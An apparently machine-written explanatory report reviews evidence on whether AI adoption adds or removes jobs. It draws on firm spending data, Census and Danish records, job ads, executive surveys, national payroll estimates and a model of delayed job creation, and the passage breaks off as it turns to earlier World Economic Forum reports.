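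Gupta and Kumar imagine an extreme case in which one reviewer catches the remaining errors of 50 bookkeeping agents. They expect the employer to eliminate the bookkeepers and keep a small team to handle exceptions. Their ratio is only an illustration, but Waymo already has one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars. If each agent did the work of one bookkeeper, employment would stay the same only if customers wanted 50 times as much bookkeeping, and few businesses need that much more.

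## Do firms that adopt AI employ more people or fewer?

An employer that hands its bookkeeping to AI agents can cut staff or use the savings to win more clients and hire. Economists have compared employers that use AI with similar employers that don't, or don't yet, and at most firms they find little difference in the number of employees. The main exception is a group of small US companies that have grown quickly since they started spending heavily on AI.

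### Payment records from 21,559 companies

Most researchers have had to guess which firms use AI, often from the kinds of people a firm employs. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) instead uses companies' payments to AI vendors, as recorded by Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for its customers. It matches these payments with headcounts that Revelio Labs compiles from people's public career profiles. The monthly data cover 21,559 US companies from January 2021 to February 2026.

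A company counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. Heavy spenders are the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee during those months, based on the number of employees they had just before.

| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of employees | 104 | 193 | 27 |
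| Median growth in headcount over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| AI spending per employee per month | none | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Effect on headcount | | −0.6% | +10.2% |
| Effect on entry-level headcount | | −1.7% | +12.0% |

Both effects for light spenders could easily be due to chance. The entry-level gain at heavy spenders conflicts with Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), who found that junior employment fell at adopters relative to other firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI.

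Companies that adopted AI were already growing faster than those that never did, so comparing the two groups would be unfair. Kharazian and colleagues instead compared each adopter with companies in the same spending group that adopted later, using only the months before those companies adopted. For example, if a heavy spender that adopted AI in January 2024 grew from 100 to 115 employees in a year, while heavy spenders that waited until 2025 grew from 100 to 104, the estimated effect would be 115 / 104, or about 11 percent more employees.

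The gap at heavy spenders grew from 2 percent three months after adoption to 7 percent after six months, 21 percent after a year and 57 percent after two years. The researchers think companies need time to learn where AI is useful. The 10.2 percent figure is an average over all these months, and the early months probably count for more because more companies have reached them. The two-year figure is the least certain, since few companies adopted that long ago.

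Teams outside engineering grew too. Heavy spenders had about 10 percent more people in sales, 8 percent more in administration and 6 percent more in customer service. This fits the idea that cheaper software lets the whole company expand. But the gain was statistically clear only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. Headcount there rose by 13 percent.

Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon is the chief economist of Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data. Ramp benefits when companies buy more software through its cards. In *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, Ramp's letter announcing the study, Kharazian advises business owners who saw no gains from AI to keep trying. Other researchers can't repeat the analysis without access to Ramp's customer records.

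### Did AI cause the growth?

Growth may lead companies to buy AI, rather than the reverse. A start-up that has just raised $10 million, for example, might hire ten people and buy them AI tools, but it would have hired most of them without the tools. A third of the adopters had venture-capital backing, compared with a tenth of the companies that never adopted. Ramp also found that a company's AI use could be predicted better from its investors than from its industry.

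Comparing early adopters with later ones solves part of this problem, because both groups are companies that buy AI. It doesn't help if companies tend to buy AI just as they start to grow, so the study checked whether the groups were already moving apart in the year before adoption. Light spenders tracked their comparison group in all 11 months checked. Heavy spenders differed from theirs in three of the 11, which is more than chance would usually produce. In the information sector, no month showed such a gap, so the result there is more believable.

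The definition of heavy spending may add to the problem, because a company that is short of staff just before it adopts AI has higher spending per employee. That makes it more likely to count as a heavy spender, and it would have filled its vacancies anyway. The data also exclude any month in which a company has fewer than five employees or spends less than $5,000 through Ramp, so they miss some companies that adopted AI and then failed.

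It is also hard to credit AI with all the growth because firms spent so little on it compared with the cost of the added staff. A heavy spender with 27 employees paid about $900 a month for AI at first, or $11,000 a year. Ten percent more staff would be nearly three more people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at the group's average salary. AI could have an effect this large if it let a small company sell a product that it couldn't otherwise have built, but much of the 10 percent growth would probably have happened anyway.

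The heavy spenders also employ too few people to tell us much about total employment. The 1,664 companies had about 44,000 employees between them, so a gain of 10.2 percent is about 4,500 jobs. The light spenders had about 770,000 employees, so a loss of 0.6 percent is about 4,600 jobs, which cancels the gain. The margin of error for light spenders runs from a loss of about 28,000 jobs to a gain of about 20,000. These job counts are rough, because the estimates weight large and small companies equally. Still, we can't tell from the study whether AI adopters as a whole added jobs.

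Headcount also leaves out freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's data to study companies that spent a lot on online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT. These companies later cut that spending, and spent about three cents more on AI for every dollar they cut. A company can therefore add employees while buying less freelance work.

### What American employers report

Between November 2025 and February 2026, about 117,000 businesses answered the US Census Bureau's questions on AI, roughly 10 percent of those it asked. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Larger firms use it more, so the share is 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. By early May 2026 the unweighted share had reached 19.8 percent, according to the Census Bureau's *Large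 Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The survey asked firms that use AI what had changed over the previous six months, and they could report several changes at once:

| What AI did | Share of AI-using firms |
|---|---|
| Enhanced work that an employee already does | 44% |
| Replaced existing software or equipment | 16% |
| Introduced a task that nobody had been doing | 11% |
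| Did a task that an employee used to do | 10% |
| Raised the number of employees | 2–3% |
| Lowered the number of employees | 2% |

Bonney and colleagues found that AI lowered employment at 2 percent of firms. The share where it raised employment is a little less certain because of rounding. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, writes that about 96 percent of AI-using firms reported no change and the rest split evenly, so about 2 percent reported an increase and 2 percent a decrease. TechInformed reports that about 5 percent of firms saw any change. The three figures on employees' tasks come from Goldschlag (2026), *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, and the figure on software comes from TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*.

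In the survey, about a third of the firms that use AI use it only to help workers with their tasks. Journalists often quote this share as 66 percent, but that figure leaves out firms where AI had no effect on tasks, which are about half of all users.

Slightly more firms reported a new task than a lost one. On Noahpinion, Noah Smith infers that AI's new tasks are probably matching the ones it takes over. But the survey counts firms, not hours of work, so a bank that hands the work of 50 clerks to AI counts the same as a shop whose owner now spends ten minutes a day checking a chatbot's writing. The losses are mostly small too, since 71 percent of the firms that replaced tasks replaced only a few. The headcount figures also count firms, and 2 percent of firms could account for very many jobs or very few.

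Managers may also misjudge AI's effect. Goldschlag expects their answers to become less reliable as firms use AI for longer, because firms reorganize around it and can no longer separate its effect from that of other changes. A manager who would have hired two more people without AI may correctly report that headcount hasn't changed.

Firms that use AI in more of their functions, and invest more in adapting their operations to it, were more likely to report that AI had cut employment. This seems to contradict the growth at Ramp's heavy spenders, but the two groups probably differ. An insurer that uses AI in claims, billing and customer service has many more clerks to replace than a start-up with 27 employees. Bonney and her co-authors don't claim that deeper use causes the cuts. Firms with deeper use were also doing better commercially, and Jarmin (2026) notes in *The Double Whammy of AI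 for Official Statistics* that AI users are more likely than other firms to expect their headcount to grow.

### Danish pay records

Denmark's tax authorities record every employee's earnings and hours each month, so researchers there don't need to rely on managers' impressions. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked these records to a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They chose 11 occupations that AI chatbots should affect early, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

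Two years after the release, pay and hours had changed by the same amount in both groups. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent in either direction. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who reported saving a lot of time, earned and worked no more or less than they otherwise would have. Headcount, hiring, departures and total pay were also no different at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Employment of early-career workers fell in these occupations, as it did in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged AI than at others.

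Workers' tasks changed more than their pay did. About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI when their employer didn't promote it, and about 17 percent when their employer did. Some drafted new kinds of content, while others checked AI output or wrote rules for using AI. Most users, 85 percent, spent the time they saved on other tasks. So AI did create new tasks, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory predicts, but people did them within their existing jobs, and employers didn't hire anyone extra.

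These results agree with Ramp's for light spenders, and they probably describe ordinary employers better than Ramp's results for heavy spenders do. But the data end in December 2024, when most people used chatbots that answer questions rather than agents that finish long tasks. An effect of up to 2 percent would also matter if it spread across a whole economy. And if fear of AI led every employer to hire less, comparing adopters with non-adopters would not reveal the decline.

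### Job ads

Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity*, studied occupations instead of firms. They used nearly all US job ads from 2019 to March 2025, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Enhance or Eliminate*. After ChatGPT's release, ads for jobs that consist mostly of structured, repetitive office tasks, such as data entry and routine customer service, fell, by 13 percent according to Método Viral's *AI in the job market*, and the remaining ads listed fewer skills. Ads for jobs in which people work with AI increased and listed more skills.

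The net effect depends on each group's share of job ads. If repetitive jobs made up 40 percent of ads, a 13 percent fall would cut total ads by about 5 percent, and ads for all other jobs would have to rise by nearly 9 percent to offset this. The largest reductions were in finance and technology. Some of the fall in technology may be a return to normal after the pandemic hiring boom.

In *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber (2026) found no reduction in total job ads at firms or in industries with more AI adoption, compared with those with less. They also concluded that AI did not cause the general slowdown in US job ads after the pandemic recovery. They looked only at totals, so their result is compatible with a shift from repetitive jobs to others within the same firm.

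### What executives expect

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90 percent said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Over the next three years, however, the executives expect AI to lower employment by 0.7 percent, with about two thirds of that fall coming from hiring fewer people. Employment falls in these forecasts because they expect AI to raise output by only 0.8 percent while raising productivity by 1.4 percent.

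American executives expect larger changes. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report that executives forecast AI will raise productivity by 2.25 percent and lower headcount by 1.2 percent over three years. The United States has roughly 135 million private-sector employees, so a 1.2 percent cut would be about 1.6 million jobs, or 45,000 a month. Barrero and colleagues think their estimates are too pessimistic for the country as a whole, because executives can't report on jobs at firms that don't exist yet or on the extra demand that arises when AI makes people richer.

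Executives may also be poor judges of what AI will do. In the four-country survey, they used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter of them didn't use it at all. But they control hiring, so their plans can bring about the cuts they forecast.

Past results may not be a good guide because firms plan to spend more on AI. US firms in one survey spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025, including hardware, training and technical support, and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026. A few firms account for most of this spending, since more than half of the executives surveyed expected to spend no more than $200 per employee. Ramp's heavy spenders started at about $400 per employee a year, which was more than the typical firm in this survey but far less than the average.

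### One firm's gain and its rivals' loss

Even if AI caused the firms that spend heavily on it to grow, the country wouldn't necessarily have more jobs. Suppose two law offices each employ 20 people and write 200 contracts a year, or 10 per person. One adopts AI, and its staff now write 12.5 contracts each. It cuts its fees, its orders rise to 300 contracts, and it needs 24 people. The effect on total employment depends on where the extra 100 contracts came from.

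| | Staff at the office with AI | Staff at the other office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All the extra contracts come from the other office | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| All the extra contracts are new business | 24 | 20 | 44 |

The office with AI grows by 20 percent in both cases, but total employment falls by 15 percent in the first and rises by 10 percent in the second. The Spanish manufacturers that bought robots may be an example of the first case, which economists call business stealing.

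Business stealing can also distort comparisons between firms. In the first case, the office with AI ends up with 2.4 times as many people as its rival, so if a researcher used the rival as the comparison group, AI would seem to have more than doubled employment at the office that adopted it. This error is probably small in the Ramp study, which compares hundreds of companies that mostly don't compete directly. But the study doesn't count jobs lost at rivals outside its sample.

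Surveys have a similar gap. If a law office that doesn't use AI loses clients to one that does and has to cut jobs, it will not appear in the Census figures as a firm where AI cut jobs. Firm-level studies also miss jobs that arise elsewhere, so the national effect could be better or worse than the effect at adopters.

Researchers can catch some business stealing by studying whole industries, because one law office's gain and another's loss appear in the same total. Liu and Webber's finding that industries with more AI don't advertise fewer jobs is therefore mildly reassuring. But an industry total leaves out losses in other industries. If a software company hires 50 people to sell an AI translation tool and translation agencies let 200 people go, the software industry's total still rises.

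## What do national employment figures show, and how soon would they show new jobs?

National employment figures reflect both the people a software company hires to sell a translation tool and the people translation agencies lay off, so they capture job changes that studies of individual firms or industries miss. But they also reflect everything else that happened to the economy in the same months.

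US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). They had added an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year (J News Network, *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports*, 2026). Unemployment still fell by a tenth of a point to 4.0 percent. The share of adults with a job was 59.3 percent (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026).

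The unemployment rate can fall while jobs disappear because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. In a town where 96 people work and 4 are looking, the rate is 4 percent. If one of the four stops looking, the rate drops to 3 percent (3 of 99), though nobody has found a job. The US labor force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. Retirement and tighter immigration policy shrink the labor force, and neither has much to do with AI.

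Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, called the November report very strong. He thinks employers can't add many jobs because nearly everyone who wants one already has one. Wage growth doesn't fit that explanation well. Hourly wages rose 3.0 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, and employers who are short of workers usually raise pay faster than that. The clearest sign of AI in the report was a gain of 13,000 manufacturing jobs, which Rainey links to investment in AI.

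### Attempts to isolate AI's effect

Goldman Sachs estimated in April 2026 that AI had reduced US job growth by about 16,000 a month over the past year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. Its economists scored occupations on how easily AI can displace workers and, using a measure from International Monetary Fund economists, on how far it can complement them. By this estimate, AI added about 9,000 jobs a month in occupations where it mainly helps people, which implies that it cut about 25,000 a month in those where it can replace them.

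Goldman's estimate of AI's effect, a loss of 16,000 jobs a month, adds up to 192,000 a year, or a little over 0.1 percent of US employment. That is too small to spot in the monthly totals. In December the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its figure for September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, a correction more than three times as large as Goldman's monthly estimate.

Goldman's economists think the true loss is smaller, because their method largely misses data-center construction and the extra demand created when AI raises incomes. The Economist's million AI jobs, spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, would average more than 20,000 a month, so adding even half of them could bring the net loss close to zero. The estimate also depends on the scores. If companies moved billing clerks' work abroad, the method could wrongly count those job losses as caused by AI.

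The Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale, found no clear effect at all. Its October 14, 2026 analysis found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The lab also tracks how quickly the mix of occupations changes, which Friedman, in *ai and jobs*, describes as a comparison with the arrival of personal computers and the internet. An index of this kind adds up the changes in each occupation's share of employment and halves the total:

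index = ½ × sum of |share now − share at the start|

Suppose clerks fall from 20 to 18 percent of workers, nurses rise from 30 to 31, and everyone else rises from 50 to 51. The changes add up to 4 points, and the index is half of that, meaning that 2 percent of workers would have to change occupations to restore the old mix. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that in the lab's first edition, in October 2025, the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the speedup had begun before generative AI was common at work.

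This index can't detect every effect of AI. If AI eliminated one job in ten in every occupation, each occupation's share of employment would stay the same and the index would be zero. It would also be zero if every paralegal stopped drafting contracts and started checking an AI's drafts.

Vanguard, the investment company, reached the most optimistic result. It found that jobs and inflation-adjusted pay had grown faster in the roughly 100 occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest of the labor market. Levanon offers a likely explanation, which is that an exposed group containing both professionals and clerks can grow even while the clerks lose jobs. The two exposure rankings that most researchers use rate much professional work as at least as exposed as clerical work, and one of them puts managers and lawyers among the workers most at risk. In the official figures for 2025, clerical and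 sales jobs fell sharply while much professional and managerial work grew faster, so one ranking is positively correlated with job growth, at +0.28.

Verschuere and Cameron also argue, in a November 2026 article for the economics site VoxEU, that AI's gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Suppose 10 million people work in exposed occupations. If AI raises employment by 3 percent for half of them and lowers it by 3 percent for the other half, the 150,000 jobs gained offset the 150,000 lost, and a study of the whole group would show no overall effect. Goldman found a loss partly because it separated the two kinds of occupation before adding up their gains and losses.

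Demand for workers also depends on how AI's help is spread across a job's tasks, which a single exposure score doesn't measure. In a model by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), employers want fewer workers in an occupation when technology gets better at doing most of its tasks. But if the technology takes over only a narrow set, such as filing expense reports, workers spend the time saved on their other tasks, and demand for them may fall less or even rise.

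Researchers also use different data. Some economists found employment losses among young workers in private payroll records. Brookings' *Research on AI and the Labor Market* explains that the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, has a much smaller sample. It is too small to compare narrow age groups by how exposed their jobs are to AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the household survey and found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than in others.

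| Who | What they compared | Result for employment |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Occupations AI can replace, and those it can help | About 16,000 fewer jobs a month |
| Yale Budget Lab | Occupations by AI use, and the overall mix of occupations | No clear effect |
| Vanguard | The 100 or so most exposed occupations with all others | Exposed occupations grew faster |

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, also found no detectable effect on employment. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and identified the exposed ones from records of how people use Claude.

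### How large an effect could "no effect" hide?

"No clear effect" can mean that AI has hardly changed employment or that the data are too noisy to show a change. Meng and Chen (2026) tested which is true in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours with it. That is about 36 hours saved for every 100 hours of use.

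The two researchers then considered an extreme case in which employers turn every saved hour into lost employment, a loss of 36 hours per 100 hours of AI use. That would mean roughly 2 percent fewer jobs, or more than 3 million. They repeated the Budget Lab's comparison of occupations and found that the data could rule out only losses above 39 hours per 100 hours of AI use, so the extreme case remains possible.

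The comparison can't rule out a loss of 3 million jobs, so it doesn't contradict Goldman's figure of 192,000 a year. The same data are also consistent with no loss at all. In a separate test of 686 occupations, Meng and Chen calculate that the margin of error would have to shrink by more than half before a finding of "no effect" could rule out the extreme case. Their method makes the doubtful assumption that AI affects every occupation in the same way per hour of use, and they made several choices after seeing the results.

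Some studies do find losses, but these are hard to attribute to AI because the affected occupations were already weakening before ChatGPT's release. Meng and Chen found that occupations with more AI use grew more slowly between 2022 and 2025 when they compared all occupations together, but the same occupations had also tended to grow more slowly between 2016 and 2019. The title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same objection. Iscenko and Millet, cited by Brookings, found that job ads fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Interest rates rose quickly that year, and technology companies stopped hiring at their pandemic pace.

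### Layoffs and the jobs nobody filled

US employers have recently announced about 16,000 job cuts a month that they attribute to AI. The match with Goldman's figure is a coincidence, because Goldman estimates the net change in jobs, while the announcements cover only losses. Employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people a month, so the announced AI cuts equal just under 1 percent of the total.

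Layoff announcements are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs because they can overstate or understate it. A company that hired too many people may blame AI because investors prefer that explanation, and some announced cuts take years or never happen. Small firms rarely announce layoffs, and a large one may not mention AI, to avoid bad publicity.

Workers report more job losses to AI than employers announce. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, conducted in the summer of 2026 for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 6 percent said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI. If those shares held for the roughly 165 million employed Americans, 5 million people would have lost jobs, or about 115,000 a month, and 10 million would have found new ones.

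Both numbers are hard to believe. Ten million is about ten times The Economist's estimate, so many people probably counted a familiar job with new AI tools as one that didn't exist before. People who lost a job don't always know why. Only about 38 people in the sample said they had lost a job because of AI, and about 75 said they had gained one, so a few mistaken answers could change either number a lot.

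Layoff announcements and this question both leave out jobs that employers never filled. Suppose four of a law office's twelve paralegals quit each year and the office replaces only two of them because AI does part of the work. After two years it employs four fewer people without having laid anybody off, and the people it would otherwise have hired don't know that they missed out on a job there.

Small changes in hiring can outweigh all the announced AI layoffs. US employers hire roughly 5 million people a month. If AI led them to hire 1 percent fewer, that would be 50,000 people a month, three times the number of announced cuts. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) measures AI-related job loss from claims for unemployment insurance. These claims are better evidence than company announcements, but graduates who haven't found a first job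 generally can't file them.

Danish records do show fewer hires. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026), by Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, measures how far employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 moved from its earlier trend, and compares this with the same measure for firms that hadn't adopted AI. Relative to those firms, adopters' employment was 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025. Adopters hired fewer people but didn't lay off more. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers. At these firms, employment was 25 percent below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7 percent below in other occupations.

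This conflicts with Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots employed as many people as other workplaces. Their data end in December 2024, and the gap in the newer study nearly doubled after that. They also defined adoption differently, by asking workers whether their employer encouraged chatbots, while the newer study asked firms whether they used AI. The newer study's result is also the opposite of Ramp's finding that small American companies grew after they began spending heavily on AI.

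Bonin and colleagues found little effect on total Danish employment, because the firms that shrank employ too few people to change the total much. If firms with 5 percent of a country's workers shrink by 11 percent, total employment falls by about half a percent, and by less if the people they don't hire find work elsewhere. Industries exposed to AI lost jobs, but the economists attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms adopting AI.

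A fall in hiring should appear in job ads before it appears in employment figures. By August 2026, ads in the US occupations most exposed to AI were 29 percent below those in the least exposed, according to Revelio Labs figures cited by Esposito and Zhang. Gibson (2026), in *AI and employment*, reports a growing decline in vacancies for the occupations most at risk, including positions that require several years' experience. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also sees early signs of automation in job ads. Smith (2026) writes in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* that two thirds of the Texas firms the bank surveyed in May used AI, up from 40 percent two years earlier. But job ads don't measure actual hires, and ads in exposed occupations were already falling before ChatGPT was released.

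### Why losses could show up before gains

Esposito and Zhang think job losses appear in the statistics first because they happen at existing firms, while many of the new jobs are at firms that don't exist yet. Their employer, micro1, recruits people to train and test AI models, so it stands to benefit if people believe AI will create work.

Census records of firms' ages show that firms that entered in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million people by 1998, or 42 percent of payroll employment. Over the same twenty years, firms that existed before 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs. Firms that entered in a given year still had about 80 percent of their original jobs five years later.

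These figures are weaker evidence about the effect of computers than they seem. A new firm can't lose jobs in the year it opens, and a firm founded in 1978 still counts as a later entrant at the age of twenty. No firm can join the older group, so that group's share would have fallen even without the personal computer. Esposito and Zhang concede that this accounting doesn't identify an effect of technology.

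They therefore also compared 84 industries by how closely 1980s patents matched their workers' tasks. By 1982, existing firms in industries with one standard deviation more exposure to automation had lost about 5 percentage points more employment, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. By 1998 the loss had grown to 9.4 points, and newer firms had added 5.9 points more than those in less exposed industries. But the margins of error for 1998 are larger than the estimates, so the gains at newer firms might not have happened.

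### A model of the delay

Esposito and Zhang built a model to estimate how long the gap between losses and gains could last. AI lowers the number of paid hours that each product needs, and it also makes new products easier to start. Total paid hours hold up only if

hours for extra sales + hours for new products ≥ hours saved on existing sales.

Suppose a law office writes 1,000 contracts a year at 10 hours each, and AI cuts the time to 9 hours, saving 1,000 hours. If clients order 60 more contracts, those take 540 hours. To keep total hours the same, the office would need another 460 hours of work from a new service, such as monitoring clients' old contracts for problems.

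The saving can start at once, but the office has to find clients before it can write more contracts, and someone has to develop the new service before it needs staff. The model assumes that the gap between each existing product's current and desired sales shrinks at a rate of 20 percent a year, so half the gap remains after about three and a half years. Founders do most of the early work on new products, and the model doesn't count their time as paid hours.

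The researchers then made computing 50 percent more efficient and cut the basic effort of starting a project by 25 percent:

| Scenario | Largest fall in paid hours | Recovery | Change after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain, sales adjust at once | 0.07% | 4.1 years | +0.27% |
| Sudden gain, sales adjust slowly | 4.6% | 3.0 years | +0.32% |
| Gain spread over seven years, sales adjust slowly | 0.23% | 6.8 years | +0.32% |

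If the fall in hours came entirely from job cuts, a 4.6 percent fall would mean losing more than 7 million US jobs, and a 0.23 percent fall would mean losing about 370,000. The smaller loss would build up over almost four years, at about 8,000 jobs a month, half of Goldman's estimate. In the sudden case, wages also fall by 9 percent at first. The low wages encourage firms to expand, so paid hours recover faster than in the gradual case.

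Whether working hours end up higher or lower in this model depends on how much people choose to work as they get richer. In the main version, people work somewhat less as their incomes rise. If they value leisure more than that version assumes, paid hours are still 0.52 percent below their starting level after 15 years, although people can buy more. A fall in hours in this model is therefore partly voluntary, but a paralegal, for example, could still lose a job she wanted to keep.

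The sizes in the table also depend on how large a gain the researchers chose. Making computing 50 percent more efficient cuts its cost by a third, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has often fallen further than that in a single year. The model assumes that every task still needs some human review. If AI improves faster, or checks its own work, losses could be larger and last longer.

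### What the data to early 2026 rule out

Esposito and Zhang compared the model with official records of jobs gained and lost in 72 industries from late 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. Existing workplaces lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, and new workplaces added more jobs than that. The loss was 1.1 percentage points larger in industries with one standard deviation more exposure to AI, but the standard error was 1.9, so this could easily be chance. More exposed industries didn't gain more jobs from new workplaces.

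These figures rule out a sudden gain of the size in the model, because a drop of 4.6 percent would have been obvious. If sales adjusted slowly, a gain that spread within two years would have cut hours by 1 to 2 percent, and employment would have visibly stalled. The data fit both a gain that spreads over seven years and no effect at all, and the researchers say payroll data can't yet distinguish the two. They expect a real effect to appear first within occupations and among young workers. The records also leave out most of 2026, when companies gave AI agents much longer tasks.

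### New firms without new payrolls

AI seems to help people start businesses. Esposito and Zhang summarize two studies that measured how much AI can help with the tasks of founding a firm. Marchesi and Tang found that after ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms rose by more than 10 percent in the industries where AI helps most, and that the new firms were more likely to survive and grow. Bena, Bian and Giannetti found an increase of about 20 percent. They also found that employment and wages rose in the industries with more start-ups, even in the occupations most exposed to AI.

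More firms don't necessarily create more jobs. The second study also found that the new firms were smaller. If AI led to 15 percent more new firms but they hired 20 percent fewer people on average, new firms would provide 8 percent fewer jobs than before (1.15 × 0.80 = 0.92). A founder who uses AI to write code, answer customers and keep the accounts may never hire anybody. Many people who apply to register a business also never start one, and new workplaces in industries exposed to AI haven't yet added more payroll jobs than new workplaces in other industries.

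Payroll figures don't include people who work for themselves. In 2024 the number of US businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million, while private payrolls in the official job-flow records grew by 0.89 million. Esposito and Zhang estimate that the increase in these businesses is equivalent to about 1.3 million payroll jobs, based on average receipts of $57,600 per business and average pay of $68,300 per payroll job. This estimate is too high, because businesses pay their expenses out of their receipts and most of these businesses are part-time. The count doesn't show how many of them exist because of AI.

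### When a new job reaches the statistics

A person who starts work today as an AI auditor at a new company would reach different official statistics at different times:

| Statistic | What delays or hides the new job |
|---|---|
| Monthly payroll count | The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates hiring at brand-new firms with a model, then corrects the total once a year from tax records |
| Employment by occupation | Each year's figures combine three years of survey answers |
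| Official list of occupations | The government last revised it in 2018 and plans the next revision for 2028 |
| Businesses without employees | The count for 2024 came out in 2026 |

The total number of jobs would therefore be roughly right within about a year, but the auditor's job would not have its own category until 2028 at the earliest. Until then, the bureau would count her among accountants, software testers or another existing group. New tasks within existing jobs may never appear in the figures.

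Esposito and Zhang simulated such delays by assuming, in the seven-year scenario, that hours in new activities reach the statistics one to three years late on average. The true fall of 0.23 percent then appeared as 0.6 to 1.0 percent, and the recovery seemed to take 7.7 to 11.7 years instead of about seven. A government that relied on the published figures would think AI was destroying three or four times as much work as it was. But the simulation assumes that the new jobs exist, so it gives a reason to wait for better data without showing that jobs are on the way.

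The two researchers propose a better measure, which divides paid hours in new activities by the paid hours that automation removed. A value above 1 would mean new work more than made up for the loss. For 1990–2018 they calculate 1.09 if they count losses only in occupations that shrank relative to overall job growth, and 2.92 if they count absolute losses. Both figures use the same count of new work, but their counts of losses differ because nobody knows how many hours people would have worked without the machines. Any such figure for AI will have the same problem.

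### Official projections to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects US employment ten years ahead. It first estimates the future labor force from the population and the share of people likely to want work. It then estimates demand for each industry's output and how many workers the industry will need to meet it. Finally, it divides each industry's jobs among occupations based on the current mix of staff, which its analysts adjust for technology and other changes.

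The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections to 2034 had employment growing by 5.2 million, or 3.1 percent, over the decade. Its current projections run to 2035 and project a decline in bank tellers and rapid growth in utilities. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compared the projections to 2034 with its own measure of how much of each occupation's work people already do with Claude, and found that occupations with more AI use were projected to grow more slowly.

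These projections can't show whether AI will leave fewer people with jobs. The bureau assumes full employment in the final year, so projected total employment depends almost entirely on the size of the labor force. It also assumes that productivity and technology will advance roughly as they have in the past. The projections are more useful for comparing occupations, though the forecast for a single occupation can be badly wrong, as it was for tellers.

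The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of total employment have been both too high and too low. In 2007 it projected 15.6 million more jobs between 2006 and 2016, but the economy added about 5.5 million, mostly because of the deep recession that began that winter. In 2017 it projected 167.6 million jobs in 2026, but the economy already had 170 million in 2024. No model of technology would have predicted the financial crisis or the high immigration of the early 2020s.

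### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* forecasts 170 million new jobs worldwide by 2030 and the loss of 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. The forum asked more than 1,000 large employers, with 14 million workers between them, which roles they expected to grow or shrink, then applied their answers to about 1.2 billion formal jobs.

Most of the expected gain comes from causes other than AI. The forum attributes much of it to the shift to clean energy, population change and wider internet access, and farmworkers and delivery drivers are among the jobs expected to grow most in number. Employers expected AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and eliminate 9 million, a net gain of 2 million, or less than 0.2 percent of the jobs in the forecast.

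Earlier editions gave very different answers:

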